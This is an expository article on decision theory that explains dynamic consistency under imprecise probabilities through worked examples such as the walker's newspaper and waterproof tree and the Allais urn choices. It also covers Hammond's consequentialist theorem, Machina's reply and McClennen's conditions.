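# Dynamic consistency of decision models with sets of probabilities and utilities

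## Decision trees, plans and sets of probabilities

An agent who faces a series of decisions under uncertainty can settle them all in advance or make each one as it comes. Its behaviour is dynamically consistent if, at each later point, it chooses what it had planned to choose there. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have studied dynamic consistency, and much of the debate goes back to papers that the economists Peter Hammond and Mark Machina published in the late 1980s.

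In the standard theory, an agent has one probability distribution over the possible states of the world and one utility function, which measures how good each outcome is. The agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities. Such an agent makes the same choices whether it plans them in advance or makes each one when it arises. But many theorists think that agents often lack the evidence for a single distribution, and they model such agents with a set of distributions. Planning in advance and choosing at the time can then lead to different choices. With sets, "dynamic consistency" also has a more mathematical sense, which applies to models of beliefs rather than to behaviour. A model is dynamically consistent in this sense if it equals the weakest (least committal) model that one can rebuild from the beliefs it specifies about the first stage and the conditional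 beliefs it specifies about the later ones.

### The walk and the waterproof

We can make this exact with little more than a small example from Huntley and Troffaes (2011), *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*. A walker is going to the Lake District tomorrow. It may rain or stay dry, and she can take a waterproof or leave it at home. With the waterproof, her day is worth 10 units of utility in rain and 15 in dry weather. Without it, the day is worth 5 in rain and 20 in dry weather. Before she leaves, she can also buy today's newspaper, which carries a forecast of either rain or no rain. Buying it lowers her utility by 1 unit in every outcome.

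A decision tree sets this out from left to right in order of time. The first node is a decision node, where the agent picks the branch, in this case whether to buy the newspaper. If she buys it, the next node is a chance node, where events outside her control determine which of the two forecasts she gets. After either forecast comes another decision node, for whether to take the waterproof, and then a final chance node for the weather. The number at the tip of each branch is the utility of the path that leads there. If she doesn't buy the newspaper, the tree goes straight to the decision about the waterproof and then to the weather. Huntley and Troffaes assume throughout that her decisions have no influence on the events, so buying a newspaper doesn't change the chance of rain.

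A plan is a choice for every decision point the agent might reach. "Buy the newspaper, take the waterproof if the forecast is rain and leave it otherwise" is a plan, and the walker has six of them. Once she has fixed a plan she has nothing left to decide, so her reward depends only on which state of the world is true. There are four states here, one for each pairing of forecast and weather. A reward that depends on the state is called a gamble, and every plan in a tree has a corresponding gamble. This turns a choice among plans, however many stages they have, into a choice among rows of a table.

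One way to solve the tree is in normal form, where the agent chooses the whole plan at the start and then carries it out. In extensive form, she instead makes each choice when she reaches its decision point.

Huntley and Troffaes define both forms to allow for agents who can't narrow their options down to one. A normal-form solution is a set of acceptable plans, while an extensive-form solution removes some branches at each decision node and leaves at least one. The two kinds of solution don't correspond one to one. Suppose (to adapt an example of theirs) that the walker has bought the newspaper and finds exactly two plans acceptable, following the forecast and doing the opposite. Taking the waterproof is then part of an acceptable plan after either forecast, and so is leaving it. An extensive-form solution would therefore have to keep all of these branches, which would also permit taking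 the waterproof regardless of the forecast, a plan she had ruled out.

### One distribution, one answer

In a companion paper, Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, put probabilities on the same tree. The newspaper predicts rain with probability 0.6. Rain follows a forecast of rain with probability 0.7, and a dry forecast with probability 0.2, which makes the overall chance of rain 0.5. The six plans then look like this, with the probability of each state at the head of its column:

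| Plan | Forecast rain, rain (0.42) | Forecast rain, dry (0.18) | Forecast dry, rain (0.08) | Forecast dry, dry (0.32) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No newspaper, waterproof | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
| No newspaper, no waterproof | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Newspaper, always waterproof | 9 | 14 | 9 | 14 | 11.5 |
| Newspaper, never waterproof | 4 | 19 | 4 | 19 | 11.5 |
| Newspaper, follow the forecast | 9 | 14 | 4 | 19 | 12.7 |
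| Newspaper, defy the forecast | 4 | 19 | 9 | 14 | 10.3 |

In normal form the walker reads off the largest number in the last column: buy the newspaper and do as it suggests.

In extensive form she has to consider the last decisions first, since the value of the newspaper depends on what she will do after reading it. After a forecast of rain, taking the waterproof has an expected utility of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 14 = 10.5, against 8.5 for leaving it, so she will take it. After a dry forecast, taking it has an expected utility of 13, against 16 for leaving it, so she will leave it. Buying the newspaper therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10.5 + 0.4 × 16 = 12.7, while not buying it has 12.5 whether or not she takes the waterproof, so she buys it and follows the forecast. Working from the last decisions back to the first is called backward induction. It gives the same plan and the same expected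 utility as the table, and she would still buy the newspaper at any price below 1.2 units.

The agreement is no accident of the figures. Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the things the agent may learn at a chance node, exactly one of which will happen, and let $X_i$ be the gamble that results from her choices after $S_i$. Her plan yields a gamble $X$ that coincides with $X_i$ whenever $S_i$ occurs. The law of total expectation then gives

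$$E(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(S_i)\, E(X_i \mid S_i).$$

Each term on the right involves only the choices made after one piece of news. If every $p(S_i)$ is above zero, the sum is largest exactly when each conditional expectation is largest. So a plan is best from the outset if and only if each of its parts is best for an agent who has just received the corresponding news. For example, if the walker leaves her waterproof at home after a forecast of rain, this lowers the value at that point by 2 units, from 10.5 to 8.5, and the value of the whole plan by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, from 12.7 to the 11.5 in the fourth row.

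Decision nodes are easier, because the best plan in a tree that begins with one is the best of its branches' best plans. Applying these two steps in turn, from the tips back to the root, covers a finite tree of any depth.

The proviso about zero is needed because if $p(S_i) = 0$, the corresponding term vanishes, and a plan with a foolish choice after $S_i$ ties with a plan that has a sensible one. The normal form keeps both plans, though an agent who reached that point would reject the foolish choice. (How to update on events of probability zero is a separate problem.) The argument also assumes additivity, meaning that the value of a plan is a sum with a separate term for each branch. This assumption is easy to overlook with one distribution because it is so standard there.

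### Why hold a set of distributions

A walker who has never read this newspaper has no obvious basis for choosing 0.7 over 0.65. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) collects several reasons to think that she need not, or even should not, pick a single probability.

The best-known reason for using sets concerns the amount of evidence. Suppose an agent knows that one coin is fair and has seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while another coin has an unknown bias and she has never seen it tossed. With a single distribution, she would most naturally assign heads a probability of 0.5 in both cases, which hides the difference in what she knows about the coins. With sets, she can assign just the value 0.5 to the first coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 to the second. In Adam Elga's example, which the encyclopedia also cites, a stranger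 pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and the agent has to judge how probable it is that toothpaste comes next. Here she cannot even appeal to the symmetry that suggested 0.5 for the unknown coin.

Another reason to use sets is that an agent may be unable to rank two options. This differs from finding them equally good, because a tiny improvement to one of two equally good options would make her prefer it, but often wouldn't if she couldn't compare them. If the agent is a committee whose members disagree, a set can also record the disagreement, which an average would hide.

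Some defenders of single distributions reply that the two coins do differ within the standard theory, since a few new tosses would barely move the 0.5 for the first coin but would move the 0.5 for the second a good deal. That is correct, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the first coin now. Miriam Schoenfield has argued that evidence always supports some precise probability, and that agents with limited computing power are merely excused from finding it. On that view, a set of probabilities reflects the agent's limitations. This dispute matters less for the theory of choice than one might expect, because an agent who is sure that a right distribution exists, but can't tell which it is, still has to decide using a set. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020), a paper on the foundations of such choices,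 treats the members of the set as candidates for a true but unknown model.

### Credal sets and lower previsions

A credal set is a closed, convex set $\mathcal{M}$ of probability distributions that represents an agent's beliefs. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means that it contains every weighted average of its members. The convexity requirement is open to dispute, but mostly when the agent's utilities are imprecise. Each distribution can be pictured as the opinion of one member of a committee.

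Each member gives a gamble $X$ an expected value $E_p(X)$. The lowest of these values is the lower prevision of $X$ and the highest is its upper prevision:

$$\underline{P}(X) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p(X), \qquad \overline{P}(X) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p(X).$$

These quantities can also be read as prices. *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions* (Miranda, 2025) traces this reading to Bruno de Finetti's idea of probability as a fair price and its extension by Peter Williams and Peter Walley. The agent will buy the gamble for any price below $\underline{P}(X)$ and sell it for any price above $\overline{P}(X)$. In between, she is undecided and does neither. With a single distribution, the two prices are equal, and their common value is the fair price.

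A closed convex set of probabilities can be recovered from its lower prevision. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, state the standard result that lower previsions satisfying a few rationality axioms correspond one to one with such sets. Recovering the set requires the lower prevision of every gamble. Knowing only the lowest probability of every event isn't enough, because two different credal sets can agree on all these probabilities.

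In the walk example, Huntley and Troffaes suppose that the walker trusts the probabilities above only to 90 per cent, and that the remaining 10 per cent could follow any distribution. Her credal set then contains every distribution of the form $0.9p + 0.1q$, where $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ is arbitrary. The lower prevision of a gamble is 0.9 times its expected value under $p$ plus 0.1 times its worst payoff. If she does without the newspaper, the lower prevision is 0.9 × 12.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 12.25 for taking the waterproof and 11.75 for leaving it. Both options had an expected value of 12.5 under the original distribution.

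A tree also requires beliefs about each stage, and one obtains these by working on the members of the set one at a time. For the marginal, the beliefs about the first stage alone, take each distribution and add up the probabilities of the states that share a forecast. In the example the probability of a rain forecast then runs from 0.54 to 0.64. For the conditional beliefs, take each distribution again and apply Bayes' rule to it, which for an event $A$ gives

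$$E_p(X \mid A) = \frac{\sum_{\omega \in A} p(\omega) X(\omega)}{p(A)}, \qquad \underline{P}(X \mid A) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p(X \mid A),$$

where $\omega$ ranges over the states in $A$. Keeping all the results, and discarding no member for having predicted badly, is element-by-element updating. After a forecast of rain, the highest probability of rain comes from the member that places the whole stray 10 per cent on "forecast rain, rain": (0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.75. The lowest is about 0.59. After a dry forecast the range is roughly 0.16 to 0.37. All of this presupposes that every member gives the forecast a positive probability, which holds here because the original distribution does.

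### Three rules for choosing

An agent can no longer maximise expected utility, because each option has a range of expected utilities. Theorists have proposed several replacement rules, three of which matter most for sequential choice. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a finite set of gambles on offer, and let $A$ be the event that the agent has learned so far. We omit $A$ if she has learned nothing.

Gamma-maximin picks the option with the highest lower prevision:

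$$\{X \in \mathcal{X} : \underline{P}(X \mid A) \ge \underline{P}(Y \mid A) \text{ for all } Y \in \mathcal{X}\}.$$

Maximality, which Walley favoured, rejects an option only if a single rival has higher expectation under every distribution in the set:

$$\{X \in \mathcal{X} : \underline{P}(Y - X \mid A) \le 0 \text{ for all } Y \in \mathcal{X}\}.$$

E-admissibility, due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, keeps an option if it is best under at least one distribution:

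$$\{X \in \mathcal{X} : \text{for some } p \in \mathcal{M},\ E_p(X \mid A) \ge E_p(Y \mid A) \text{ for all } Y \in \mathcal{X}\}.$$

If the credal set has just one member, all three reduce to maximising expected utility. With more members, they can give three different answers to the same question. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show this in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* with a non-sequential choice. There are two states, and the probability of the first lies anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Option $f$ pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, option $g$ pays 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and option $h$ pays 0.4 in both.

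Gamma-maximin selects $h$, whose lower prevision is 0.4, against 0.25 for each of the bets. E-admissibility keeps both bets but rejects $h$. Whatever the probability of the first state, one of the bets has an expected value of at least 0.5, so $h$ is never the best of the three. Maximality keeps all three options. Bet $f$ has a higher expected value than $h$ only where the probability of the first state is above 0.4, and $g$ only where it is below 0.6, so neither bet beats $h$ across the whole set.

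The option $h$ is maximal but not E-admissible. Under every distribution in the set, some bet is better than $h$, but which bet it is depends on the distribution. Maximality compares options in pairs, so $h$ survives because neither bet is better than it under every distribution. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, the distribution that supports an option under maximality may change with the rival, while E-admissibility requires one distribution that supports it against all rivals at once. Every E-admissible option is therefore also maximal. The difference between the rules depends partly on which options are available. If the agent may toss a fair coin to decide between $f$ and $g$, she has a fourth option worth 0.5 under every distribution, and this eliminates $h$ under maximality too. Schervish and colleagues cite a theorem of Walley's that maximality and E-admissibility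 coincide when the menu contains all such mixtures and the set of probabilities is closed.

Troffaes (2018) observes in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that as the credal set shrinks, maximality and E-admissibility can only eliminate options. Gamma-maximin, by contrast, can respond to learning by choosing an option it had rejected. If the probability of the first state is narrowed to between 0.25 and 0.35, $g$ has a lower prevision of 0.65, so Gamma-maximin switches from $h$ to $g$. The other two rules had already kept $g$ and now eliminate the rest. Gamma-maximin nearly always recommends a single option, while the other two often leave several. Critics find it too cautious because it considers only the worst expectation.

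When maximality or E-admissibility permits several options, the agent need not consider them equally good. Take the walker without a newspaper. Under her original distribution, taking the waterproof and leaving it behind had the same expected utility, so a bonus of 0.01 for leaving it would have settled her choice. Under the 90 per cent model, the difference in expected utility ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so both rules permit both options, with or without the bonus.

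Tastes can be imprecise as well. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich describes a college graduate who cannot put precise numbers on her chances in medical school or on the attraction of life as a physician. A set of utility functions can represent such tastes, much as a credal set represents beliefs.

With these rules in place of expected utility, the proof that normal and extensive form agree no longer goes through. It needed the value of a plan to be a sum over branches, and lower previsions satisfy only an inequality:

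$$\underline{P}(X + Y) \ge \underline{P}(X) + \underline{P}(Y).$$

The two bets show how far apart the sides can be. Each has a lower prevision of 0.25, yet an agent who holds both receives 1 for certain, because the distribution that is worst for $f$ is best for $g$. The branches of a plan can offset each other in the same way, making the worst case for the whole plan better than the worst cases of its parts combined. An agent who looks at one branch at a time will miss this. Under maximality and E-admissibility, she doesn't have a single number for each plan that she could break into parts. This raises the question of when choosing step by step reproduces the best plan.

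## What Machina and Hammond meant by dynamic consistency

An agent who chooses step by step can depart from the best plan even when she knows every probability. This can happen if her ranking of plans can't be represented by a sum with one term for each branch. Economists argued over this form of the problem before most of them turned to sets of probabilities. Their standard example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described a pair of choices between lotteries (rewards with known probabilities) in which people commonly depart from expected utility.

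### The Allais choices as a tree

Howard Raiffa later turned the Allais choices into a problem with two stages. In Lotito's retelling (*Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*), an urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and the agent draws one at nine o'clock. If it is orange, she receives a fixed prize. If it is white, she chooses between \$1 million for certain and a lottery that pays \$5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. At five to nine she has to announce what she will choose if the ball is white. At five past nine, if it was white, she makes the choice.

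Consider two versions of this tree, which differ only in the prize for an orange ball. Multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives the lottery that each plan amounts to:

| Prize for an orange ball | Plan: take the sure million | Plan: take the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| \$1 million | \$1 million for certain | 10% \$5 million, 89% \$1 million, 1% nothing |
| Nothing | 11% \$1 million, 89% nothing | 10% \$5 million, 90% nothing |

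When people face each row as a single choice, the most common pattern is to take the certain million in the top row and the 10 per cent chance of \$5 million in the bottom row. No utility function $u$ allows both. With amounts in millions, the choice in the top row means that

$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u(1)$ from both sides and adding $0.89\,u(0)$ gives

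$$0.11\,u(1) + 0.89\,u(0) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.90\,u(0),$$

which is the opposite of the usual choice in the bottom row.

At five to nine, an agent in this tree with the usual preferences plans to take the sure million if orange pays \$1 million, and the lottery if orange pays nothing. After she draws a white ball, her remaining options are the same in both versions, so if she considers only these, she will make the same choice in both. Taking the million breaks her plan in the version where orange pays nothing, and taking the lottery breaks it in the other.

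Any agent who violates the independence axiom can plan on one option and then choose another. Under this axiom, mixing two lotteries with a common third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose an agent prefers $A$ to $B$, but prefers a lottery that gives $B$ with probability $p$ and $Q$ otherwise to one that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $Q$ otherwise. In a decision tree where she reaches a choice between $A$ and $B$ with probability $p$ and receives $Q$ otherwise, she will plan on $B$ and then take $A$.

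### Changed plans without changed tastes

People also abandon plans because their tastes change, and this requires no uncertainty at all. Robert Strotz analysed the case in 1956 for a consumer who plans her spending over time. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days she has to wait for it. If she can have \$100 in 365 days or \$110 in 366, she prefers the \$110, since 110/367 is about 0.300 and 100/366 about 0.273. A year later the \$100 is available at once and counts in full, while the \$110 is a day away and counts for only 55, so she takes the \$100. (Discounting at a constant daily rate never causes such a reversal, because the ratio between the two values stays the same.)

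Hammond gives a starker example in *Rationality in Economics*, that of a potential addict. A teenager would most like to smoke for a few years and then stop; her second choice is never to start, and her last is to smoke for life. Once she has started, however, she will prefer to continue. If she is naive, she starts with the intention of stopping and ends up smoking for life, the outcome she originally liked least. If she foresees the change in her preferences, she never starts.

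The agent with the urn has no such change of taste. She ranks the four lotteries in the table the same way at five past nine as at five to nine. But before the draw she compares complete lotteries, and afterwards she compares only the parts that remain. Expected utility removes this source of conflict, but not the conflict caused by changing tastes. An agent who maximises expected utility at every moment, but discounts as in the example above, will still abandon her plans.

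### Hammond's premises

Hammond wanted to derive the axioms of expected utility from the way an agent behaves in decision trees. He published his theorem in 1988, and *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) restates it for trees with known probabilities. The theorem starts from a behaviour norm, Hammond's term for a rule that specifies which moves are acceptable at each decision node of each tree. At least one move must be acceptable at every node, and several may be. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent has a preference ranking.

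The norm must cover every finite tree that one can build from a given set of consequences, however hypothetical the tree. The proof relies on this unrestricted domain because it lets Hammond present the agent with any tree he needs.

The next condition is consistency in subtrees. If $T$ is a tree and $T(n)$ is the part of it that starts at node $n$, the norm must accept the same moves at every decision node of $T(n)$, whether one regards that node as part of $T$ or of $T(n)$. Hammond calls this "almost tautological", since an agent who has reached $n$ faces only $T(n)$. He also calls it "dynamic consistency", although it doesn't involve plans. Even the naive smoker satisfies it, because she carries on smoking whether one looks at the whole tree or only at the part after she has started, and what she intended beforehand doesn't matter.

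The premise that does most of the work is consequentialism. Let $F(T)$ be the feasible set, which contains every lottery over consequences that some plan in $T$ yields, and let $\Phi(T)$ be the set of lotteries that can result if the agent makes only acceptable moves. One builds both sets backwards from the tips. At a decision node, one collects the lotteries from all the branches (for $\Phi$, only from the acceptable ones). At a chance node, one takes a lottery from each branch and weights it by the branch's probability. Hammond then requires that

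$$F(T) = F(T') \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi(T) = \Phi(T').$$

So an agent must choose the same lotteries in any two trees that make the same lotteries available, whatever the trees' shapes. In most of the later literature, including Machina's reply, "consequentialism" means only that an agent chooses at a node without regard to branches that can no longer occur. The naive smoker satisfies this narrower condition but not Hammond's. With a single decision among the three outcomes, she would choose to smoke for a few years and stop, but in the two-stage tree she ends up smoking for life.

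A person can judge acts by their consequences alone without using a utility function. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea distinguishes two versions of consequentialism. In the utility-based version, a utility function on consequences governs the player's preferences, while the preference-based version restricts the preferences directly. The utility-based version implies the preference-based one, but a counterexample shows that the converse can fail. Hammond's premise is about choices and doesn't involve utility, so he too has to obtain the utility function from somewhere else.

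He uses continuity to obtain it. Continuity means that if the probabilities in a tree approach a limit, and a move is acceptable all along the way, the move must also be acceptable at the limit.

### How the axioms follow

The walker from the Lake District shows how an ordering emerges. Without a newspaper, maximality and E-admissibility let her take the waterproof or leave it, with or without the 0.01 bonus for leaving it. But she would never leave it without the bonus if she could leave it with the bonus. Suppose all three options are open to her, one of them immediately and the other two through a second decision. There are three such trees. Consistency in subtrees fixes what she accepts at the second decision, which restricts what she can end up choosing from the tree as a whole:

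| Open at once | Open at a second decision | Possible chosen sets for the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| Leave with bonus | Take, leave | {bonus}, {take, leave}, {all three} |
| Take | Leave, leave with bonus | {take}, {bonus}, {take, bonus} |
| Leave | Take, leave with bonus | {leave}, {take, bonus}, {all three} |

All three trees have the same feasible set, so consequentialism requires the same chosen set in each. No set appears in all three rows, so the walker cannot satisfy Hammond's premises. The same construction shows that an agent with cyclic preferences cannot satisfy them either. Hammond proves in general that the norm must amount to maximising a transitive and complete ranking, meaning one that also compares every pair.

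Independence follows from reversing the order of a draw and a decision. Let $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\nu$ be lotteries and $\alpha$ a probability above zero. In one tree, a draw comes first. With probability $\alpha$ it leads to a choice between $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and otherwise to $\nu$. In the other tree, the agent chooses at the start between the mixtures $\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\nu$ and $\alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu$. The feasible sets are the same, so consequentialism requires the same result from both trees. In the tree that starts with the draw, consistency makes her choose between $\lambda$ and $\mu$ as she would if nothing else were at stake. Writing $\succsim$ for "at least as good as", we get

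$$\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\nu \succsim \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu \iff \lambda \succsim \mu.$$

This is the independence axiom, and the usual Allais choices violate it. The restriction to positive probabilities is essential because at $\alpha = 0$ both mixtures are $\nu$, and the equivalence would make all lotteries equally good.

If an event of unknown probability replaces the draw, the same reversal gives a form of the sure-thing principle. When two options have the same result if the event does not occur, the agent must rank them as she would after learning that it has occurred.

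These conditions do not yet imply expected utility maximisation. An agent can satisfy them all while always maximising the probability of the best outcome and considering the middling one only to break ties. Suppose one lottery yields the best outcome with probability $0.5 + \varepsilon$ and otherwise the worst, and another yields the best or the middling outcome with probability 0.5 each. She accepts only the first for every positive $\varepsilon$, but only the second when $\varepsilon$ is zero. Adding continuity rules out such agents and leaves only those who maximise the expected value of a utility function. Continuity is a substantive demand, since some moral views give one consideration absolute priority over another, but it plays no part in the dispute with Machina.

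Hammond claims less for the theorem than many readers have. In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, he concedes that such arguments "do not really justify" maximising expected utility with subjective probabilities. He thinks they show that anyone who proposes another theory should explain how to use it in decision trees as well as in one-off choices.

### Prerationality

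*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) reformulates the original theorem, then thirty-four years old, in terms of regret. The relevant regret follows a foreseeable mistake, not bad luck after a sensible bet. Leonard Savage gave an example of a foreseeable mistake. A man buying a car for \$2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio because the total of \$2,228.41 seems hardly different. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay \$93.85 for a radio.

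Hammond now starts with a family of "base relations", one for each event the agent might learn, which determine which choices between two options are regrettable. The family is prerational if some rule of behaviour, defined on all finite trees, leads at every node to exactly those feasible lotteries that she would choose without regret. He proves that a family is prerational if and only if each relation is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, and the family satisfies a strict form of the sure-thing principle. The strict form rules out events that the agent treats as negligible. If Hammond also assumes continuity and that her tastes do not depend on the state, she must maximise expected utility with a positive probability for every state.

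Hammond no longer treats consistency in subtrees as a separate axiom, because it follows from his definition of behaviour. He lets the agent revise her plan at every node and counts only the first move of her current plan as actual behaviour, so her behaviour is the same in a subtree as in the full tree. He grants that plans will typically be inconsistent over time but considers this irrelevant, because only the moves have consequences.

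The new version doesn't derive completeness from anything weaker. An agent who faces two options has to do something, and if she accepts both, Hammond's definitions record her as indifferent. Grilo (2026), *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, is an online summary of the 1988 paper. In the discussion below it, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that such a result shows only that one can represent an agent's behaviour as if she had complete preferences, not that she must have them when she deliberates. This seems right, but the theorem still restricts what she does. As the three trees show, the walker cannot accept both options in every pair she finds incomparable. If she wants to satisfy the premises, her choices have to fit a single ranking, even if she regards parts of it as arbitrary.

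### Machina's reply

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) agrees that a rational agent should do what she planned, but denies that she must treat the rest of the tree as if it were the whole. The argument against the Allais agent assumes that after a white ball is drawn, she ignores the orange ones. This assumption is consequentialism in the narrower sense, and it makes her evaluate each branch separately. An agent who violates independence doesn't evaluate branches separately, so the argument assumes what she rejects.

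Such an agent can instead keep the whole lottery in view. Let $V$ represent her ranking of complete lotteries, and let $Q$ be the prize for an orange ball. At five past nine she ranks each remaining option $Z$ by

$$V_Q(Z) = V(0.11\,Z + 0.89\,Q).$$

The orange branch can no longer occur, but she still includes it in her calculation. She therefore makes the same comparison after the draw as before it, and takes the option she had planned. Machina describes the risk she has run as gone "in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant.

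She might feel this way because drawing white is lucky when orange pays nothing, and she may be more willing to gamble with winnings she hardly expected. When orange pays a million, drawing white isn't lucky in that way, since an orange ball would have made her a millionaire anyway.

The reply works for any function $V$, which is both a strength and a weakness. Machina defines preferences after the draw so that plan and choice agree, much as Hammond defines behaviour so that it is the same in tree and subtree. In *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, Gul and Lantto (1990) conclude that Machina's requirement by itself does not restrict how an agent may rank lotteries.

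In Machina's best-known example, a mother has a son, a daughter and one treat that she cannot divide. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Expected utility rules out this preference, because if the treat is worth $u$ to her whichever child has it, the toss is also worth $0.5u + 0.5u = u$. Suppose she tosses the coin and her daughter wins. If the mother ignored the past, she would again prefer a toss to handing over the treat, and she would keep tossing without end. Instead, she gives her daughter the treat because her son has had his chance.

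Her behaviour is clearly reasonable, and it depends on a branch that can no longer occur. This makes the case a convincing counterexample to the idea that rational agents always ignore such branches. It is less clear whether it helps the Allais agent. Gul and Lantto suggest that the example depends on fairness and on the indivisible prize, and may be less relevant to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Bets on an urn don't raise the same question of fairness. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that the debate has mostly concerned aversion to risk and ambiguity, though analogous considerations apply to preferences for fairness.

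Hammond's general answer to such cases is to describe the consequences more fully. "The daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" then counts as a better consequence than "the daughter gets the treat outright". After one toss, a second adds nothing, so the mother maximises expected utility after all. Similarly, when an agent wants to honour an earlier resolution, Hammond counts whether she keeps it as part of the consequences. He admits that going on in this way makes consequentialism a tautology, but he would rather people argue about which consequences matter than about the doctrine.

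But fuller descriptions of consequences cause a problem for the unrestricted domain. The norm must cover every tree that can be built from the consequences, including one in which the daughter gets the treat "after a fair toss" although there was no toss. Hammond accepts hypothetical problems, but this one seems incoherent. The proofs of ordering and independence rely on moving consequences freely between trees, and a consequence fits into fewer trees when it contains more history.

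Machina's approach has its own difficulty, which is deciding how far back the agent should look. Hammond raises this question for a society of two people that rejects an option only if both prefer some other option. One person ranks four options in the order $b, d, a, c$ and the other in the order $a, c, b, d$. With all four available, the society rejects $c$ because of $a$, and $d$ because of $b$. Now suppose it must first choose between two routes, one leading to a choice between $a$ and $d$ and the other to a choice between $b$ and $c$. If it takes the route to $a$ and $d$, it can no longer choose $b$, the only option that both people prefer to $d$. To reject $d$, the society has to remember that $b$ was once available. Hammond adds that it may also have passed over some better option before the decision tree began, in which case the tree no longer describes the whole problem.

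The same worry applies to risks. If the Allais agent has to count the orange balls after the draw, it isn't obvious why she shouldn't also count every gamble she took before five to nine. Someone has to decide where her problem begins, though this doesn't make Machina's agent inconsistent. The starting point makes no difference for an agent who maximises expected utility.

### McClennen's three conditions

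Hammond and Machina use the same words for different conditions, so readers can easily misread one as contradicting the other. The philosopher Edward McClennen separated the conditions by distinguishing three standpoints from which an agent can judge her remaining options at a node. She can ask which options she finds acceptable at that point, which of the plans she accepted at the start she can still carry out, or what she would do if the rest of the tree were a new problem.

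McClennen, like Machina, uses "dynamic consistency" to mean that the answers to the first two questions agree. Separability requires the agent to choose at the node as she would in the brand-new problem. This is Machina's consequentialism and, in substance, Hammond's consistency in subtrees. Plan reduction applies at the start of the tree. It requires the agent to judge plans only by the lotteries they yield, and to treat a plan the same whether she carries it out through one choice at the outset or stage by stage. In *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), a chapter of his book on dynamic choice, McClennen finds both parts in Hammond's consequentialism. So for Hammond, agreement between plan and later choice follows from the other premises.

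Together the three conditions rule out the usual Allais choices. Plan reduction makes the agent's plan in each version of the urn problem match her choice in the corresponding row of the first table. Dynamic consistency carries the plan through to five past nine, and separability makes her choice at that time the same in both versions. She must therefore choose the same way in both rows. An agent with the Allais preferences has to give up at least one condition, and Lotito shows what happens in each case. Take someone who would prefer the sure million to the lottery in a direct choice, and put her in the version where orange pays nothing:

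| Type of agent | Plan before the draw | Choice after a white ball | Condition she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Lottery | Sure million | Dynamic consistency |
| Machina's | Lottery | Lottery | Separability |
| Sophisticated | Sure million | Sure million | Plan reduction |

The sophisticated agent foresees that she will take the million after a white ball, so she plans to take it, even though she would have picked the other lottery in a single choice between the same two complete lotteries. Machina's agent closely resembles McClennen's "resolute" chooser, who sticks to a plan because she adopted it.

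Few people defend the myopic agent, and the argument is mainly about the other two conditions. The usual case for separability is that agents without it end up badly off by their own lights in some trees. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), the philosopher Johanna Thoma replies with a dilemma. If an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects are part of what she ultimately cares about, one cannot call her behaviour in the tree irrational merely because of the outcomes it leads to. If she values prospects only as a means to outcomes, she can avoid the harmful choices without adopting separable preferences. If Thoma is right, the behaviour of non-separable agents in trees cannot by itself show that rationality requires expected utility.

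### How much non-expected utility survives

A weaker condition would let the past affect choices, but only in some ways. Gul and Lantto propose one for trees with two stages. Suppose an agent considers some lottery the best available at the start, and later reaches a node where it is still available and she has no options she lacked at the start. Choosing that lottery must then still be acceptable. She still has the lottery she wanted and has gained no new options, so neither disappointment nor elation gives her a reason to change her mind.

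They also consider a condition that makes trees easier to solve, and illustrate it with a commuter. She finds two plans optimal: to drive if it rains and cycle if it's sunny, or to take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny. Driving in rain and walking in sunshine must then be optimal too. Otherwise she couldn't settle what to do in one kind of weather without checking her plans for the other. (The walker who accepted only following the forecast and defying it would fail this test.)

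Both conditions are equivalent to betweenness, provided that the agent's plans always maximise a continuous ranking of lotteries that favours better prizes. Her preferences satisfy betweenness if, whenever she is indifferent between two lotteries, she is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Betweenness is weaker than independence, and preferences that satisfy it can accommodate many observed departures from expected utility, including the Allais choices. The mother violates it because she is indifferent between the two options but prefers the coin toss to either.

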